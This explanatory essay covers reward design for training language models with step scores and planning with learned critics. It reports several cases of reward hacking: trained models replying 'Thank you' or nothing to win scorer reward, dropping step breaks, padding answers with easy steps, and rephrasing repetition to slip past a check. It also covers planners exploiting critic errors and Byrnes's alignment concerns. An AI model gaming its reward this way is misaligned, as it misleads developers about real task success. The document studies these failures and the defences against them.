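With this change, training was stable for over 200 updates. These are the average accuracies on the five benchmarks, in per cent:

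| Model | Before training | Step scores only | Verified answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Step scores alone did about as well as verified answers alone, and the runs with step scores needed about 30 per cent as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks. The combined reward averaged 53.3 per cent, but nearly all of its lead comes from one small benchmark, AMC23, where it got 82.5 per cent and the other two got 60. On the remaining four benchmarks, it averaged 46.0 per cent, against 45.4 and 45.3 for the other two. The gains of 2 to 3 points on the other two models are probably a better guide to how much combining the rewards helps.

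Taking the minimum of the step scores delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. In the runs with step scores alone, the model eventually began to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing, starting at update 270 in the main run. The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave these harmless openings high scores. Taking the minimum doesn't help when a response has only one step. It also gives the model no reason to continue, because another step can lower the minimum but never raise it.

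Checking the model's answers on a tenth of the problems was enough to stop this. An empty reply gets no reward from the answer check, and the checked problems were chosen at random, so the model presumably couldn't limit its empty replies to the unchecked ones.

Cheng and colleagues also saw hacking that had little to do with the process reward model. Training compares each response with others to the same problem by subtracting a baseline. One version subtracted the other responses' average step score from every step, so if two responses had equal total scores, the one with more steps came out worse. The model stopped leaving blank lines, so its whole solution counted as a single step. Calculating the baseline per *token* (the small piece of text a language model writes at a time) removed the incentive to use fewer steps.

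### Rewarding a change in the chance of success

The other way to avoid counting the same answer many times is to keep the value estimates but reward only the change in them from one step to the next, as potential-based shaping does. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) does this with the chance of reaching a right answer. A step that raises the chance from 0.3 to 0.5 gets a reward of 0.2, and a step that only restates the question gets none.

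The chance of success depends on which model or procedure finishes the solution. Setlur and colleagues measure progress by the success rate of a *prover*, a model or procedure different from the model in training. They don't use the model in training because ordinary training on outcomes already uses that model's own advantages, so adding them as a reward leads to the same updates.

A stronger prover isn't always better. Suppose the model in training succeeds 20 per cent of the time after a good step and 10 per cent after a poor one. A prover that gets four attempts and keeps the best succeeds 59 per cent of the time after the good step and 34 per cent after the poor one, which widens the gap from 10 percentage points to 25. With 32 attempts, it succeeds 99.9 and 96.6 per cent of the time, and the gap shrinks to 3.3 points. If a prover can solve the problem after any step, its success rate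 gives the model no information about which steps are good.

Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding each step by a strong prover's chance of success after it, instead of by the change in that chance. The models they trained this way only rephrased the question. A strong prover can still succeed after any number of rephrasings, so each one earned a high score. This is close to a pure case of conflation, because the scores were accurate forecasts of the prover's success.

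Rewarding the change worked much better. On Google's Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, it raised accuracy by more than 7 percentage points over outcome rewards alone, and it matched their accuracy with about a sixth as much training data. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both, even though the models being trained soon surpassed it.

This method rewards each step for its own progress without adding the progress of later steps, so the model can't gain by accumulating them. The model can still earn reward for a step that helps the prover but not the model itself. Setlur and colleagues therefore want a prover whose scores for steps don't conflict too much with those of the model being trained, and they also keep the outcome reward.

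If a developer adds up the changes in score, the changes over a detour that ends where it began need to cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping with a fixed potential. If a network predicts the changes directly, its errors may not cancel, and the model could earn reward for the detour. The last score should also come from the verified answer, because otherwise the scorer's high score for "Happy Birthday" stays in the total after the earlier scores cancel.

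### PRIME, VinePPO and doing without a critic

PRIME, a method that Ganqu Cui and colleagues published in 2025, gets step scores without step labels. Its scorer is a language model trained on whole responses, each marked only right or wrong. The score for any piece of a response is

β log (probability under the scorer / probability under a reference model)

where β is a constant. Liu and colleagues describe these as *implicit* process rewards, because a scorer built in this way learns to score steps as a by-product. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, so the logarithms for the pieces add up to the logarithm for the whole. Ten thinking steps and a wrong answer therefore add up to the scorer's verdict on that response, however many steps it has.

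The verdict can still be wrong, and Cheng and colleagues point out that implicit methods rely heavily on verified answers. In their comparison, a model trained with PRIME averaged 48.9 per cent on the five benchmarks. PURE, on the same base model, averaged 48.3 per cent with verified answers and 49.3 per cent with step scores. A different team trained the PRIME model, so the near tie is weak evidence about how the methods compare.

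VinePPO (2024), by Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues, replaces the learned critic with sampling. A language model can restart from any point in a response, so VinePPO has the current model finish the solution several times from a given point and uses the share of correct answers as that point's value. If 6 of 8 attempts succeed from just before a step and 2 of 8 succeed from just after it, the step's advantage is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5.

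The model is still rewarded only for its final answer, so it can't accumulate reward along the way. There is no critic network whose mistakes it could learn to exploit, and the values can't become outdated because they always come from the current model. The disadvantages are the computing time for the extra attempts and the noise in the estimates. If the true chance of success is 0.75, an estimate from eight attempts is typically off by about 0.15, which hides small differences between steps.

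GRPO, a popular algorithm, does without step values altogether. It samples a group of responses to the same problem and gives every token in a response the same advantage:

A = (R − average R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group)

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, object that this punishes the sound steps of a failed response as much as the wrong ones. They keep the outcome reward but use a large general-purpose language model to list the wrong steps in each response, and subtract a penalty from the reward for those steps only. With a reward of 2 for a right answer and a penalty of 1, their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 37.0 per cent over seven benchmarks, compared with 34.5 per cent for GRPO.

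The size of the penalty matters. Xie and colleagues varied it on a smaller model while keeping the reward for a right answer at 2:

| Penalty for a wrong step | Average accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28.8 |
| 1 | 29.4 |
| 2 | 28.5 |
| 5 | 27.4 |

With a penalty of 2, a wrong step in a successful response gets 2 − 2 = 0, the same as a sound step in a failed one. With a penalty of 5, it gets −3, which is less than any sound step gets in a failed response. The differences in accuracy are small, but Xie and colleagues were able to explain them. When the penalty was too heavy, the model filled its responses with long, simple, correct steps, so responses got longer and the reward per token rose while accuracy fell.

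### Turn rewards for agents that use tools

A language model that acts as an agent may exchange dozens of messages with a user and query search engines or databases before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. According to *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), assigning credit gets harder as these exchanges grow longer, and developers have responded by creating many ways to score individual turns. Reports from 2026 are mixed on whether these scores help.

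*Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed example. Its agent handled customer requests for an airline, with another language model playing the customer, and succeeded if the database ended up in the right state. The first set of rewards for individual turns looks sensible. The agent received 1 for a tool call that exactly matched the reference solution, 0.3 for looking something up, 0.1 for any other change to the database, and a small penalty for an error or a repeated call.

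| Training of the 30-billion-parameter model | Success rate (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 58.0 |
| Outcome reward only | 68.0 |
| First set of turn rewards | 54.0 |
| Recalibrated turn rewards | 69.5 |

Although each lookup earned 0.3, Modecrua and colleagues report that training discouraged lookups the agent needed, rather than encouraging endless ones. Lookups were equally common in successful and failed conversations, so they did not predict success. In failed conversations, the penalty for the outcome outweighed the small bonus. The recalibrated version set each reward according to how strongly that kind of turn correlated with success. Lookups then earned 0, and changes to the database outside the reference solution earned −0.1.

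The drop from 68 to 54 is weaker evidence against turn rewards than it appears. Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70 per cent of the gap to a lower learning rate in the run with turn rewards. Another run with only an outcome reward, using plain GRPO, also ended at 54.0. The recalibrated rewards beat the outcome reward by only three conversations out of 200.

*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) compares having a language model score each turn with giving every turn the same score for the whole conversation. On multi-turn tasks, the agent got 33.0 per cent with separate turn scores and 35.6 per cent with the shared score. On two other sets of tasks, the results differed by less than a point. The paper calls its turn scores naive and leaves better ones to later work.

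Other designs deal more directly with the risk that an agent will collect turn rewards for their own sake:

- **Paying once.** *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) gives an agent that operates a computer a bonus for using tools, but only if the call succeeds, does more than read information, and doesn't repeat an earlier call with the same arguments. This stops the simplest loop. An agent could still earn the bonus again by changing an argument.
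- **Averaging.** *AdaReasoner* (2026) scores each tool call from 0 to 4 and uses the average, so ten perfect calls are worth no more than one. Extra calls can still dilute a bad one. If one call scores 2 and another 4, the average is 3, and eight more perfect calls raise it to 3.8.
- **Paying for information.** *A²TGPO* (2026) builds on an earlier method that rewards a turn by how much it raises the probability that the model gives to the true answer. If a search raises it from 0.05 to 0.30 and the next lowers it to 0.20, the turns earn 0.25 and −0.10. These differences cancel too, unless training rescales each turn separately. The method needs to know the true answer.

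Some tasks have no answer to check, so a developer can't use an outcome reward. *CM2* (2026) uses a checklist instead. On three benchmarks of tool use, a model with 8 billion parameters trained this way scored 8 to 12 points higher than one given supervised training, in which a model imitates examples. This comparison doesn't show how well an outcome reward would have worked.

### When step scores are worth the trouble

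GRPO learns from outcome rewards only when the responses in a group receive different rewards. If a model solves a problem 30 per cent of the time, only about 6 per cent of groups of eight contain no success, so most groups are informative. If it solves the problem 1 per cent of the time, 92 per cent of groups contain only failures and provide no training signal. Step scores are therefore most useful on problems the model almost never solves, and when verified answers are scarce, as in PURE's runs with answers to a tenth of the problems. They can also save training time when the final accuracy is about the same.

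The case for step scores is weaker when a model already succeeds fairly often and a program can check its answers. Liu and colleagues conclude that process reward models are more clearly useful for choosing among finished solutions than for training, where outcome rewards sometimes do better and noisy step scores can lead to reward hacking. Cheng and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts. Setlur and colleagues put the gains from earlier automatically labelled process reward models at only 1 to 2 per cent.

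As with other rewards for progress, developers who use step scores should track success separately, if necessary on problems whose answers aren't used in the reward. In PURE's run with step scores alone, the step rewards rose at update 270 while verified accuracy fell sharply.

The number of steps per response is also worth watching. It fell to one when the model stopped leaving blank lines, and the model gave no solutions at all once it replied with "Thank you". Response length is harder to interpret. Length and reward per token both rose in Xie and colleagues' successful runs and in those with too heavy a penalty, and only accuracy distinguished the two groups.

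Training that rewards verified answers also needs monitoring. Cheng and colleagues combined these rewards with doubled step scores in one run. Through update 360, no response marked correct was highly repetitive or had hit the length limit. Some did one or the other at update 361, and the answer check still rewarded them because it looked only at the answer. Training collapsed at update 365. Marking such responses as wrong didn't help much, since the model learned to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition measure couldn't detect. The team saved a copy of the model only every 50 updates, so a developer who checked only copies saved on that schedule would have found a working model at update 350 and a broken one at update 400.

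## Planning with a learned critic

Learned rewards and step scores can go wrong during training, and a critic can also cause problems after training if a planner consults it. The planner compares many courses of action, so one wrong estimate can decide which one the agent takes.

### From imagined steps to an action

This kind of planner needs a *world model*, a program that predicts the next state and reward for any action. Some world models are learned, and others are hand-written simulators. The planner chooses an action as follows:

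1. It starts from the agent's estimate of the current state.
2. It proposes a sequence of H actions. H is the planner's *horizon*.
3. The world model predicts the result of the first action, then uses that predicted state to predict the result of the second, and so on.
4. The planner adds up the predicted rewards and adds the critic's value for the final state.
5. It adjusts the sequence, or tries others, and keeps the one with the best score.
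6. The agent carries out the first action or the first few, observes what really happened, and plans again.

Engineers call this *model-predictive control*. As in the corridor, the score discounts the critic's value once for each step of the plan. If the critic's value for the final state is too high by e, the plan's score is too high by γᴴe, which shrinks as the horizon H gets longer.

In the corridor example, with γ = 0.9, a planner looking one step ahead from the middle cell sent the agent into a storeroom whose door locked behind it, because the critic scored the storeroom at 1.3 instead of 0. A planner looking two steps ahead also simulates the step after the agent enters the storeroom. If the world model predicts that the episode ends there without reward, entering scores 0 and leaving by the exit scores 0.9. The critic's error then has no effect, because the simulated episode ends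 before the planner uses the critic.

But the world model may never have seen the door lock. If it predicts that the agent can wait inside, the plan "enter, wait" scores 0.81 × 1.3, or about 1.05, and the agent still goes in. A longer horizon reduces the planner's reliance on the critic by relying more on the world model:

| Steps ahead (H) | Weight of a critic error, γ = 0.99 | Chance that every predicted step is right, at 98 per cent each |
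|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 98% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 82% |
| 50 | 0.61 | 36% |
| 100 | 0.37 | 13% |

The last column is too pessimistic for most real cases because it counts any mistake as a failure. Many mistakes don't affect the task, and the agent can correct some of the others when it plans again.

Some planners shorten the chain of predictions by predicting the results of whole subgoals instead of single actions. *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (Wang, Wang and Pajarinen, 2026) presents one for problems such as planning a route over several days with a limited travel budget. It searches over a fixed set of learned subgoals. For each one, the world model predicts the resulting state and the total reward along the way in a single step, and a learned critic scores the states where the search stops. The method did better than strong competitors. It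 discounts once per subgoal, however long the subgoal takes, which simplifies the search but gives the critic more influence than discounting every step would. With a discount factor of 0.99, a critic error after three subgoals of 20 steps each keeps 97 per cent of its weight, compared with 55 per cent if every step were discounted.

### Why the best-scoring plan is usually overrated

Suppose that all plans are equally good, and that the critic's errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner will usually pick an overrated plan, and the more plans it compares, the larger the overestimate:

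| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

Economists call this the winner's curse, after the bidder who wins an auction by overestimating what the item is worth. Here the chosen plan turns out worse than expected, but the agent loses nothing by choosing it, because every other plan would have turned out the same.

Now suppose the plans' true values also vary with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best-scoring of 100 plans scores about 3.5 but has a true value of about 1.8, so about half its score is error. It is still much better than a random plan. The best-scoring of 1,000 has a true value of about 2.3. With errors like these, more search keeps improving the result even though the overestimate keeps growing.

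Rare, large errors change this. Suppose a flaw in the critic makes it score one plan in a thousand above all the others, although that plan is really worth −5.

| Plans compared | Average true value if no plan hits the flaw | Chance that at least one does | Average true value overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 63% | −2.3 |

The critic is the same in every row. Comparing 100 plans gives a slightly better result than comparing ten, but comparing 1,000 gives a far worse one. A test of the critic on 300 random plans would miss the flaw about three times in four, so good average accuracy is weak evidence that a critic is safe to use for choosing among many plans.

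A longer horizon also gives the planner more plans to choose from, which can outweigh the benefit of the smaller γᴴ. With two possible actions at each step, there are two one-step plans and about a thousand ten-step plans. If γ = 0.99, each plan ends in a different state, and the errors are normal and independent, the highest-rated of equally good plans is overrated by 0.6 at one step, 2.9 at ten and 4.9 at 50. Beyond about 50 steps, discounting lowers the figure, but it is still 4.2 at 100. Real planners can't compare that many plans, and many plans end in similar states with similar errors, so the growth is slower in practice.

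### LeCun's architecture

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to build general-purpose AI around this kind of planner. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent that minimises a cost, which he also calls energy or discomfort, instead of maximising reward. The cost of a state has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

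IC, the *intrinsic cost*, measures immediate discomfort and contains the agent's basic drives. LeCun's examples include damage, low battery charge, curiosity, and pleasure at seeing people happy. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds violations of hard-coded rules of behaviour. LeCun wants IC to stay fixed so that neither learning nor outside interference can make the agent drift towards bad behaviour.

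TC is the *trainable cost*, or critic. The agent's memory stores past states and the intrinsic cost at each one. In the simplest form of training, the critic learns to predict from a stored state the intrinsic cost recorded some time later. This saves the planner from running the world model far into the future, which is slow. The critic also supplies subgoals. The intrinsic cost and the trainable cost are each weighted sums of several parts, and a module called the *configurator* sets the weights, so it can make the agent concentrate on one learned cost for a while.

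Because every module is differentiable, the planner can calculate how a small change to each action would change the total cost, and adjust the whole plan to lower it. Planning takes a lot of computation, so the agent can also train a policy to copy the planner's choices and then act without planning. If the planner has been exploiting a mistake in the critic, the policy learns to exploit it too.

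LeCun generally scores a plan by adding up C(s) over all the imagined steps, and C(s) includes the critic's forecast. Taken literally, this counts the same expected future at every step, the same mistake that did harm in the three-state example. Suppose an agent in the near cell of the corridor looks three steps ahead, with the critic's usual values of 1 for the near cell and 0.9 for the middle one. Leaving earns 1. Going back, forward and back again earns no reward, but the critic's values add up to 0.9 + 1 + 0.9 = 2.8, so the agent stays. The paper is only a sketch, and an engineer could avoid the problem by using the critic only for the final state.

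In the lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) divides the objectives differently. A task objective measures how far the agent is from its goal, and fixed *guardrail* objectives apply to every state in the imagined sequence. The agent plans at several levels, with guardrails at each. In his example of a trip from New York University to Paris, the top level minimises the distance to Paris. The level below must then minimise the distance to the airport, and the next level must get the traveller down to the street and into a taxi.

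Each level therefore pursues an intermediate goal as its own objective. If the flight is cancelled, the lower level will keep heading for the airport until the level above changes its objective. LeCun's design allows for this because the agent replans as it acts, but replanning works only if the upper level detects that going to the airport will no longer get the agent to Paris.

### Byrnes's objection

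In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2023) argues that the planner will search for the critic's mistakes. He starts with the intrinsic cost. LeCun doesn't specify how to compute something like "people nearby are happy", so Byrnes supposes that engineers would ask people to label video frames, train a network to predict the labels, and then freeze that network inside the intrinsic cost.

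The agent now relies on two learned functions in situations unlike their training data. The frozen network must recognise happy people in scenes that no labeller saw, and the critic must predict the intrinsic cost of plans that no agent has tried. Byrnes thinks ordinary testing won't resolve either problem, because the agent's search works like an adversary. An agent that likes videos of happy people might start editing its own and discover that a strange texture sharply raises the frozen network's score. An agent able to invent new technology could consider plans unlike anything in history. If the critic greatly underestimates the cost of even one of them, the search for a low-cost plan will favour that one.

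A reader replied that the intrinsic cost in LeCun's design would probably take the world model's internal representation as input instead of raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might lessen the first problem, but it raised another. The world model keeps learning, so its representation keeps changing, but the intrinsic cost is supposed to stay fixed.

In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, Byrnes (2026) extends the argument to any agent that chooses its actions mainly by reinforcement learning or planning. He compares this way of choosing actions to adjusting an image to maximise an image classifier's output, which produces a bizarre pattern that no one would recognise as the object. He also points out that in most such agents, a part of the reward function that has never been triggered doesn't affect what the agent currently wants. He excludes today's language models because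 he thinks they still choose their actions mostly by imitating people.

LeCun's design partly addresses the point about unused penalties. His planner applies the intrinsic cost directly to imagined states, so a guardrail can rule out a plan even if the agent has never broken it. If the planner also used the critic only for the final state, critic errors would matter only for what happens after the horizon. Within the horizon, Byrnes's second problem would mostly disappear, but the first would remain. However, the paper's formula adds the critic's forecast at every step, so a critic error anywhere along the plan can still make a bad plan look good.

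LeCun has also argued that this is what makes such systems safe. In a comment reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), he rejects building AI without goals and says that an objective-driven system must obey its guardrails "by construction". This is true in the narrow sense that a planner that treats a guardrail as a strict limit will never choose a plan that the guardrail function marks as a violation. The plan could still cause harm if the function fails to recognise the harm, the world model fails to predict it, or it happens after the planning horizon. If the guardrail is only one cost among several, as in the slides, a large enough gain on the task could also outweigh it.

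The slides suggest planning for the worst case when the world model predicts several possible outcomes. This helps when the model's predictions reflect its uncertainty. It would not have kept the agent out of the storeroom, because that world model predicted only one outcome, that the agent could wait inside.

In a later interview, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun describes how reinforcement learning corrects a value function that has over- or underestimated a move, but he doesn't address Byrnes's objection. An agent can correct its value function after losing a game of Go, but Byrnes is worried about plans where the first failure would already do too much harm. LeCun and Byrnes disagree partly about how soon agents will be capable of such plans, and partly about whether anyone can write a guardrail function that withstands a strong search.

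### Evidence from games

Go provides an example of a strong planner with a serious gap in its judgment. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, a program that combines tree search with a learned value and plays better than any human. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it wasn't good at Go. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, which KataGo treated as safe until it was too late. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help.

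KataGo's world model was perfect, because the rules of Go determine exactly what each move does. More search made the attack less reliable but didn't stop it. Presumably, either the danger was too many moves ahead for the search to reach, or KataGo's networks steered the search away from the moves that would have revealed it.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to repair the fault: training on hand-made positions of this kind, training repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some of these defences worked against known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new versions of the ring.

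These results show that a critic can still have large errors after an enormous amount of training. They are weaker evidence that a planner will find such errors by itself, because a separate program had to be trained to find them. KataGo's search made it stronger in most of its games.

Search can also make an agent harder to exploit. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, studied a card game with hidden hands. The champion program, ByteRL, plays from its network without search. Rubin's agent considers many plans for its whole turn, samples cards the opponent might hold, simulates one reply, and scores the result with a learned value. It won 51.35 per cent of 10,000 games against ByteRL. Without search, the same network won only 26.8 per cent.

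Rubin then trained attackers against each program:

| Program attacked | Attacker's wins after training (per cent) |
|---|---|
| ByteRL, no search | 90.1 |
| Search, 16 sampled sets of hidden cards | 61.9 |
| Search, 64 sampled sets | 69.3 |

Search seems to have helped, but ByteRL also has a different network, so the table can't show how much of the difference came from search. The attacker also did better against the version that sampled more sets of cards. Rubin didn't test how well the agent resists the attacker with the larger amount of search it used in the official matches.

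### Evidence from robots and language models

In Ren, Salamatian and colleagues' *V-VLAPS* (2026), a simulated robot arm carried out tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. A pretrained model proposed short sequences of movements, and a planner tested them in a simulator. The researchers compared this planner with a version that also used a small critic, trained to predict how likely the robot was to succeed, and how soon.

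| Search time per attempt | Success without critic (per cent) | Success with critic (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 seconds | 87.4 | 87.4 |
| 1,800 seconds | 88.4 | 91.6 |

More search made the critic more useful. Early in a task, the critic gave nearly the same low score to every option, so it couldn't help the planner choose between them. With more time, the search reached states where the scores differed. The gain is small, and each of the five sets of tasks had only 100 attempts. Still, these results show no sign of the search exploiting the critic.

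One likely reason is that the critic only guided the search. The planner kept going until a plan succeeded in the simulator or time ran out, so overrating a state could waste time but couldn't make a failed plan count as a success. Ren and colleagues used the same simulator for planning and testing, which gave the planner a perfect world model that a real robot wouldn't have.

A language model searching for a solution to a math problem usually has no such check. Charlie Snell and colleagues studied this kind of search in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024). In *beam search*, the model writes several possible next steps, a process reward model scores them, and the model continues from the best. With a small compute budget, beam search did better than writing complete solutions and choosing among them. As the budget grew, the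 advantage shrank and often reversed. More beam search made results worse on easy problems but usually still helped on harder ones. Some high-scoring solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only a step or two long.

Snell and colleagues also let the search look a few steps further ahead before scoring each option, which should have made the scores more reliable. But the search did worse for the same total amount of computing, because the extra steps used up so much of it.

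Fei Yu, Yingru Li and Benyou Wang found a similar reversal in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), using two language models and two kinds of scorer. With enough samples, search guided by a scorer did worse than sampling solutions independently. The scorer sometimes ranked the candidates so badly that the search discarded every path to a right answer. This failure was worse on difficult or unfamiliar problems, whereas Snell and colleagues saw the clearest decline on easy ones. The two studies may have found different faults, with more search mainly finding overrated paths when most are already good, and a single misjudgment removing all the good paths when they are rare. The models in both studies are well behind those of 2026, so the budgets at which search began to make results worse may no longer apply.

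### Safeguards and their costs

If four critics make independent errors, averaging their scores halves the standard deviation of the error, and the best of 100 equally good plans is overrated by 1.25 instead of 2.5. But critics trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. If they share half of the error variance, the overestimate stays above about 1.8 however many critics there are. Each extra critic also adds computation to planning.

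**Pessimism.** The planner can subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each plan's score, usually estimated from how much the scores from several critics differ. Suppose the critic scores 100 familiar plans, each worth 0, with a standard error of 0.1, and 100 unfamiliar plans, each worth −1, with a standard error of 1. The highest score is about 0.25 among the familiar plans and about 1.5 among the unfamiliar ones, so the planner picks an unfamiliar plan, which is worse. Subtracting twice the standard error lowers these scores to about 0.05 and −0.5, and the planner picks a familiar plan.

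But with 1,000 unfamiliar plans, the highest score is about 0.24 even after the penalty, and the planner makes the wrong choice again. The penalty therefore has to grow with the amount of search. It also makes the planner reject some good plans, since an unfamiliar plan that is really worth 1.5 would score −0.5 on average.

In his interview, LeCun suggests the opposite use of uncertainty. He says a system should be able to predict how reliable its predictions are, and should try actions whose results it is unsure of to learn from them. That makes sense in a simulator, where a bad result does little harm and the critic can learn from it. A designer might therefore reward uncertainty during training and penalise it after deployment, but an agent that never explores after deployment can't discover that its critic is out of date.

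A designer can limit how many plans the agent compares. In the table with the rare flaw, comparing 100 plans was better than comparing 1,000. But to choose a limit, the designer must know roughly how common the flaw is. A limit also gives up real gains. In Rubin's card game, the agent kept getting stronger as it considered more plans per turn, from 12 to 96. The number of plans can also be misleading, because a planner that follows the slope of the critic's score, as LeCun's can, may need only a few adjustments to reach a flaw that random search would take thousands of attempts to find.

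**Familiar plans.** Ren and colleagues' planner considers only movements that the pretrained model generates. This keeps the search close to behaviour the critic was trained on, but the planner can't find a good plan that the model never generates. Jessica Taylor described a method with a firmer guarantee in *Quantilizers* (2016). The agent picks at random from the top-scoring tenth of the plans that a trusted policy would produce, rather than taking the best-scoring plan. Any harmful plan is then at most ten times as likely as under the trusted policy alone.

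In the example with the rare flaw, this gives a 1 per cent chance of the bad plan and an average true value of about 1.2, slightly higher than in any row of the table. The chance of disaster doesn't increase with the number of plans considered, but it accumulates over repeated decisions, reaching 63 per cent after 100. The guarantee also depends on how good the trusted policy is.

Byrnes thinks making an agent want to stick to familiar kinds of plans is promising, but he expects the obvious ways of doing this to severely limit its ability to learn, make new connections and do research. This is a serious drawback for the uses LeCun has in mind, since a planner meant to design new materials has to consider materials that nobody has made.

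**Subtasks that keep the original reward.** The safeguards so far deal with errors in the critic. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton et al., 2023) deals with subgoals that ignore the main task. An agent often learns a skill, such as getting to a doorway, by training only on a subtask whose reward usually leaves out everything else the designer cares about. In a *reward-respecting* subtask, the agent still gets all the main task's rewards along the way, plus a bonus that depends on a feature of the state where the skill ends.

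Suppose a robot can reach a doorway in three steps by crossing a flower bed or in six by going round, and crossing gives a reward of −1 on the second step. With γ = 0.9 and only a bonus of 1 for reaching the doorway, the robot learns to cross the flower bed because it's quicker. If the original reward is also included, crossing is worth −0.9 + 0.9³ = −0.17 and going round is worth 0.9⁶ = 0.53, so the robot learns to go round.

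If the bonus is above about 4.6, the robot crosses the flower bed again, because the benefit of arriving sooner outweighs the damage. But the bonus only affects how the agent learns the skill. When the planner later considers using the skill, it counts the main-task rewards the skill is expected to collect and the state where the skill ends, and leaves out the bonus. The robot therefore goes to the doorway only when the planner expects this to help with the main task.

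In experiments on small grid worlds, Sutton and colleagues found that skills learned in this way were more useful for planning than skills that took the shortest route to bottlenecks such as doorways. In LeCun's trip to Paris, the level heading for the airport would then count the fare and the time as well as the distance left. This approach would not correct a critic that overrates being at the airport, since the planner still uses the critic to judge the state where the last skill ends.

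## Testing whether an intermediate step has become a goal

In ordinary conditions, an agent that uses a step as a means behaves just like one that seeks the step for its own sake. Several tests can reveal the difference, but how to interpret their results depends on what counts as a goal, which researchers disagree about.

### What would count as a goal

Steven Byrnes's *My AGI Threat Model* (2021) describes an agent that plans with a learned critic. In his view, the agent wants whatever the critic rates highly. The reward function may only detect whether someone is pressing a button, but the critic scores the concepts in the agent's world model, and these concepts can be as abstract as the idea that the universe is infinite.

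Such a critic has to rate intermediate steps highly, or the agent couldn't break a problem into parts. In one of Byrnes's examples, the critic rates "inventing a better microscope" highly, and the planner notices that a smaller laser would make the microscope possible, so the critic needs to rate "inventing a smaller laser" highly too. Byrnes worries that the critic could keep rating a step highly after it stops serving the original goal. Suppose a programmer who cares about climate change builds an AI to do what the programmer wants. The AI should try to solve climate change only because the programmer wants it solved, but it could end up wanting to solve it as an end in itself.

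Byrnes originally wrote that the critic might differ from the reward function, and counted this as a fault. A commenter objected that the two are supposed to differ. If an agent gets reward for being high up, the top of a slide gives high reward but has low value, because the agent will soon be at the bottom. The critic should be judged by whether it correctly predicts future reward. Byrnes accepted the correction, and his post now compares the critic with the *sum* of the reward.

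He also explained that he'd had a different kind of judgment in mind. A person may put on their shoes while picturing the sweets they are about to buy, in which case they are judging the outcome. After many trips, they may put on their shoes without picturing anything, because doing so has come to seem good. Byrnes thinks brains make both kinds of judgment. In the objection, the commenter doesn't dispute that a planner will act on a high score, whichever kind of judgment produced it.

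Alex Turner questions the assumption that training an agent with reward makes reward its aim. He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, those computations are mostly about rubbish and bins, so the robot may come to seek tidy rooms without wanting to press the button itself. Turner counts an agent as aiming at reward only if it reliably picks reward over completing the task when it can have only one.

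One critic replied that reward almost never matches the task perfectly, so an agent that works out what will earn reward earns slightly more of it than one that simply does the task, and training favours the first agent. Others answered that this slight advantage may not determine which agent training produces, since training also favours some kinds of solution for other reasons. Turner limited his claim to methods that train a policy directly, without planning. He later accepted that language models are a harder case for his claim, because they have been trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, and reinforcement learning could strengthen existing thoughts about reward.

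In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes two opposing demands on reward. It has to be simple enough to serve as a training signal, and it is also supposed to be what the agent tries to achieve. If Turner is right, reward can train an agent without becoming its goal, so an engineer can't learn the agent's goal by reading the reward function.

Richard Ngo doubts that terminal and instrumental goals can be told apart. He compares goals to genes, using the genes for chlorophyll as an example. These genes evolved early, and later genes had to be compatible with them, but they have no special status. We could still call them "terminal" and correctly predict that a plant's other genes will evolve to help pass them on. Ngo thinks goals develop in the same way, as strategies for achieving early goals become entrenched and lead to further strategies. He would describe a goal by identifying the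 other goals it has power over and how easily it can be replaced.

Several people defended the distinction. One pointed out that instrumental goals depend on beliefs. Someone who eats spinach only for their health will stop if they learn it isn't healthy, but liking chocolate doesn't depend on a belief like that. Another noted that many people work for years at jobs they never come to love. A third compared subgoals to employees, whom a company usually dismisses when they stop being useful, though some become hard to remove.

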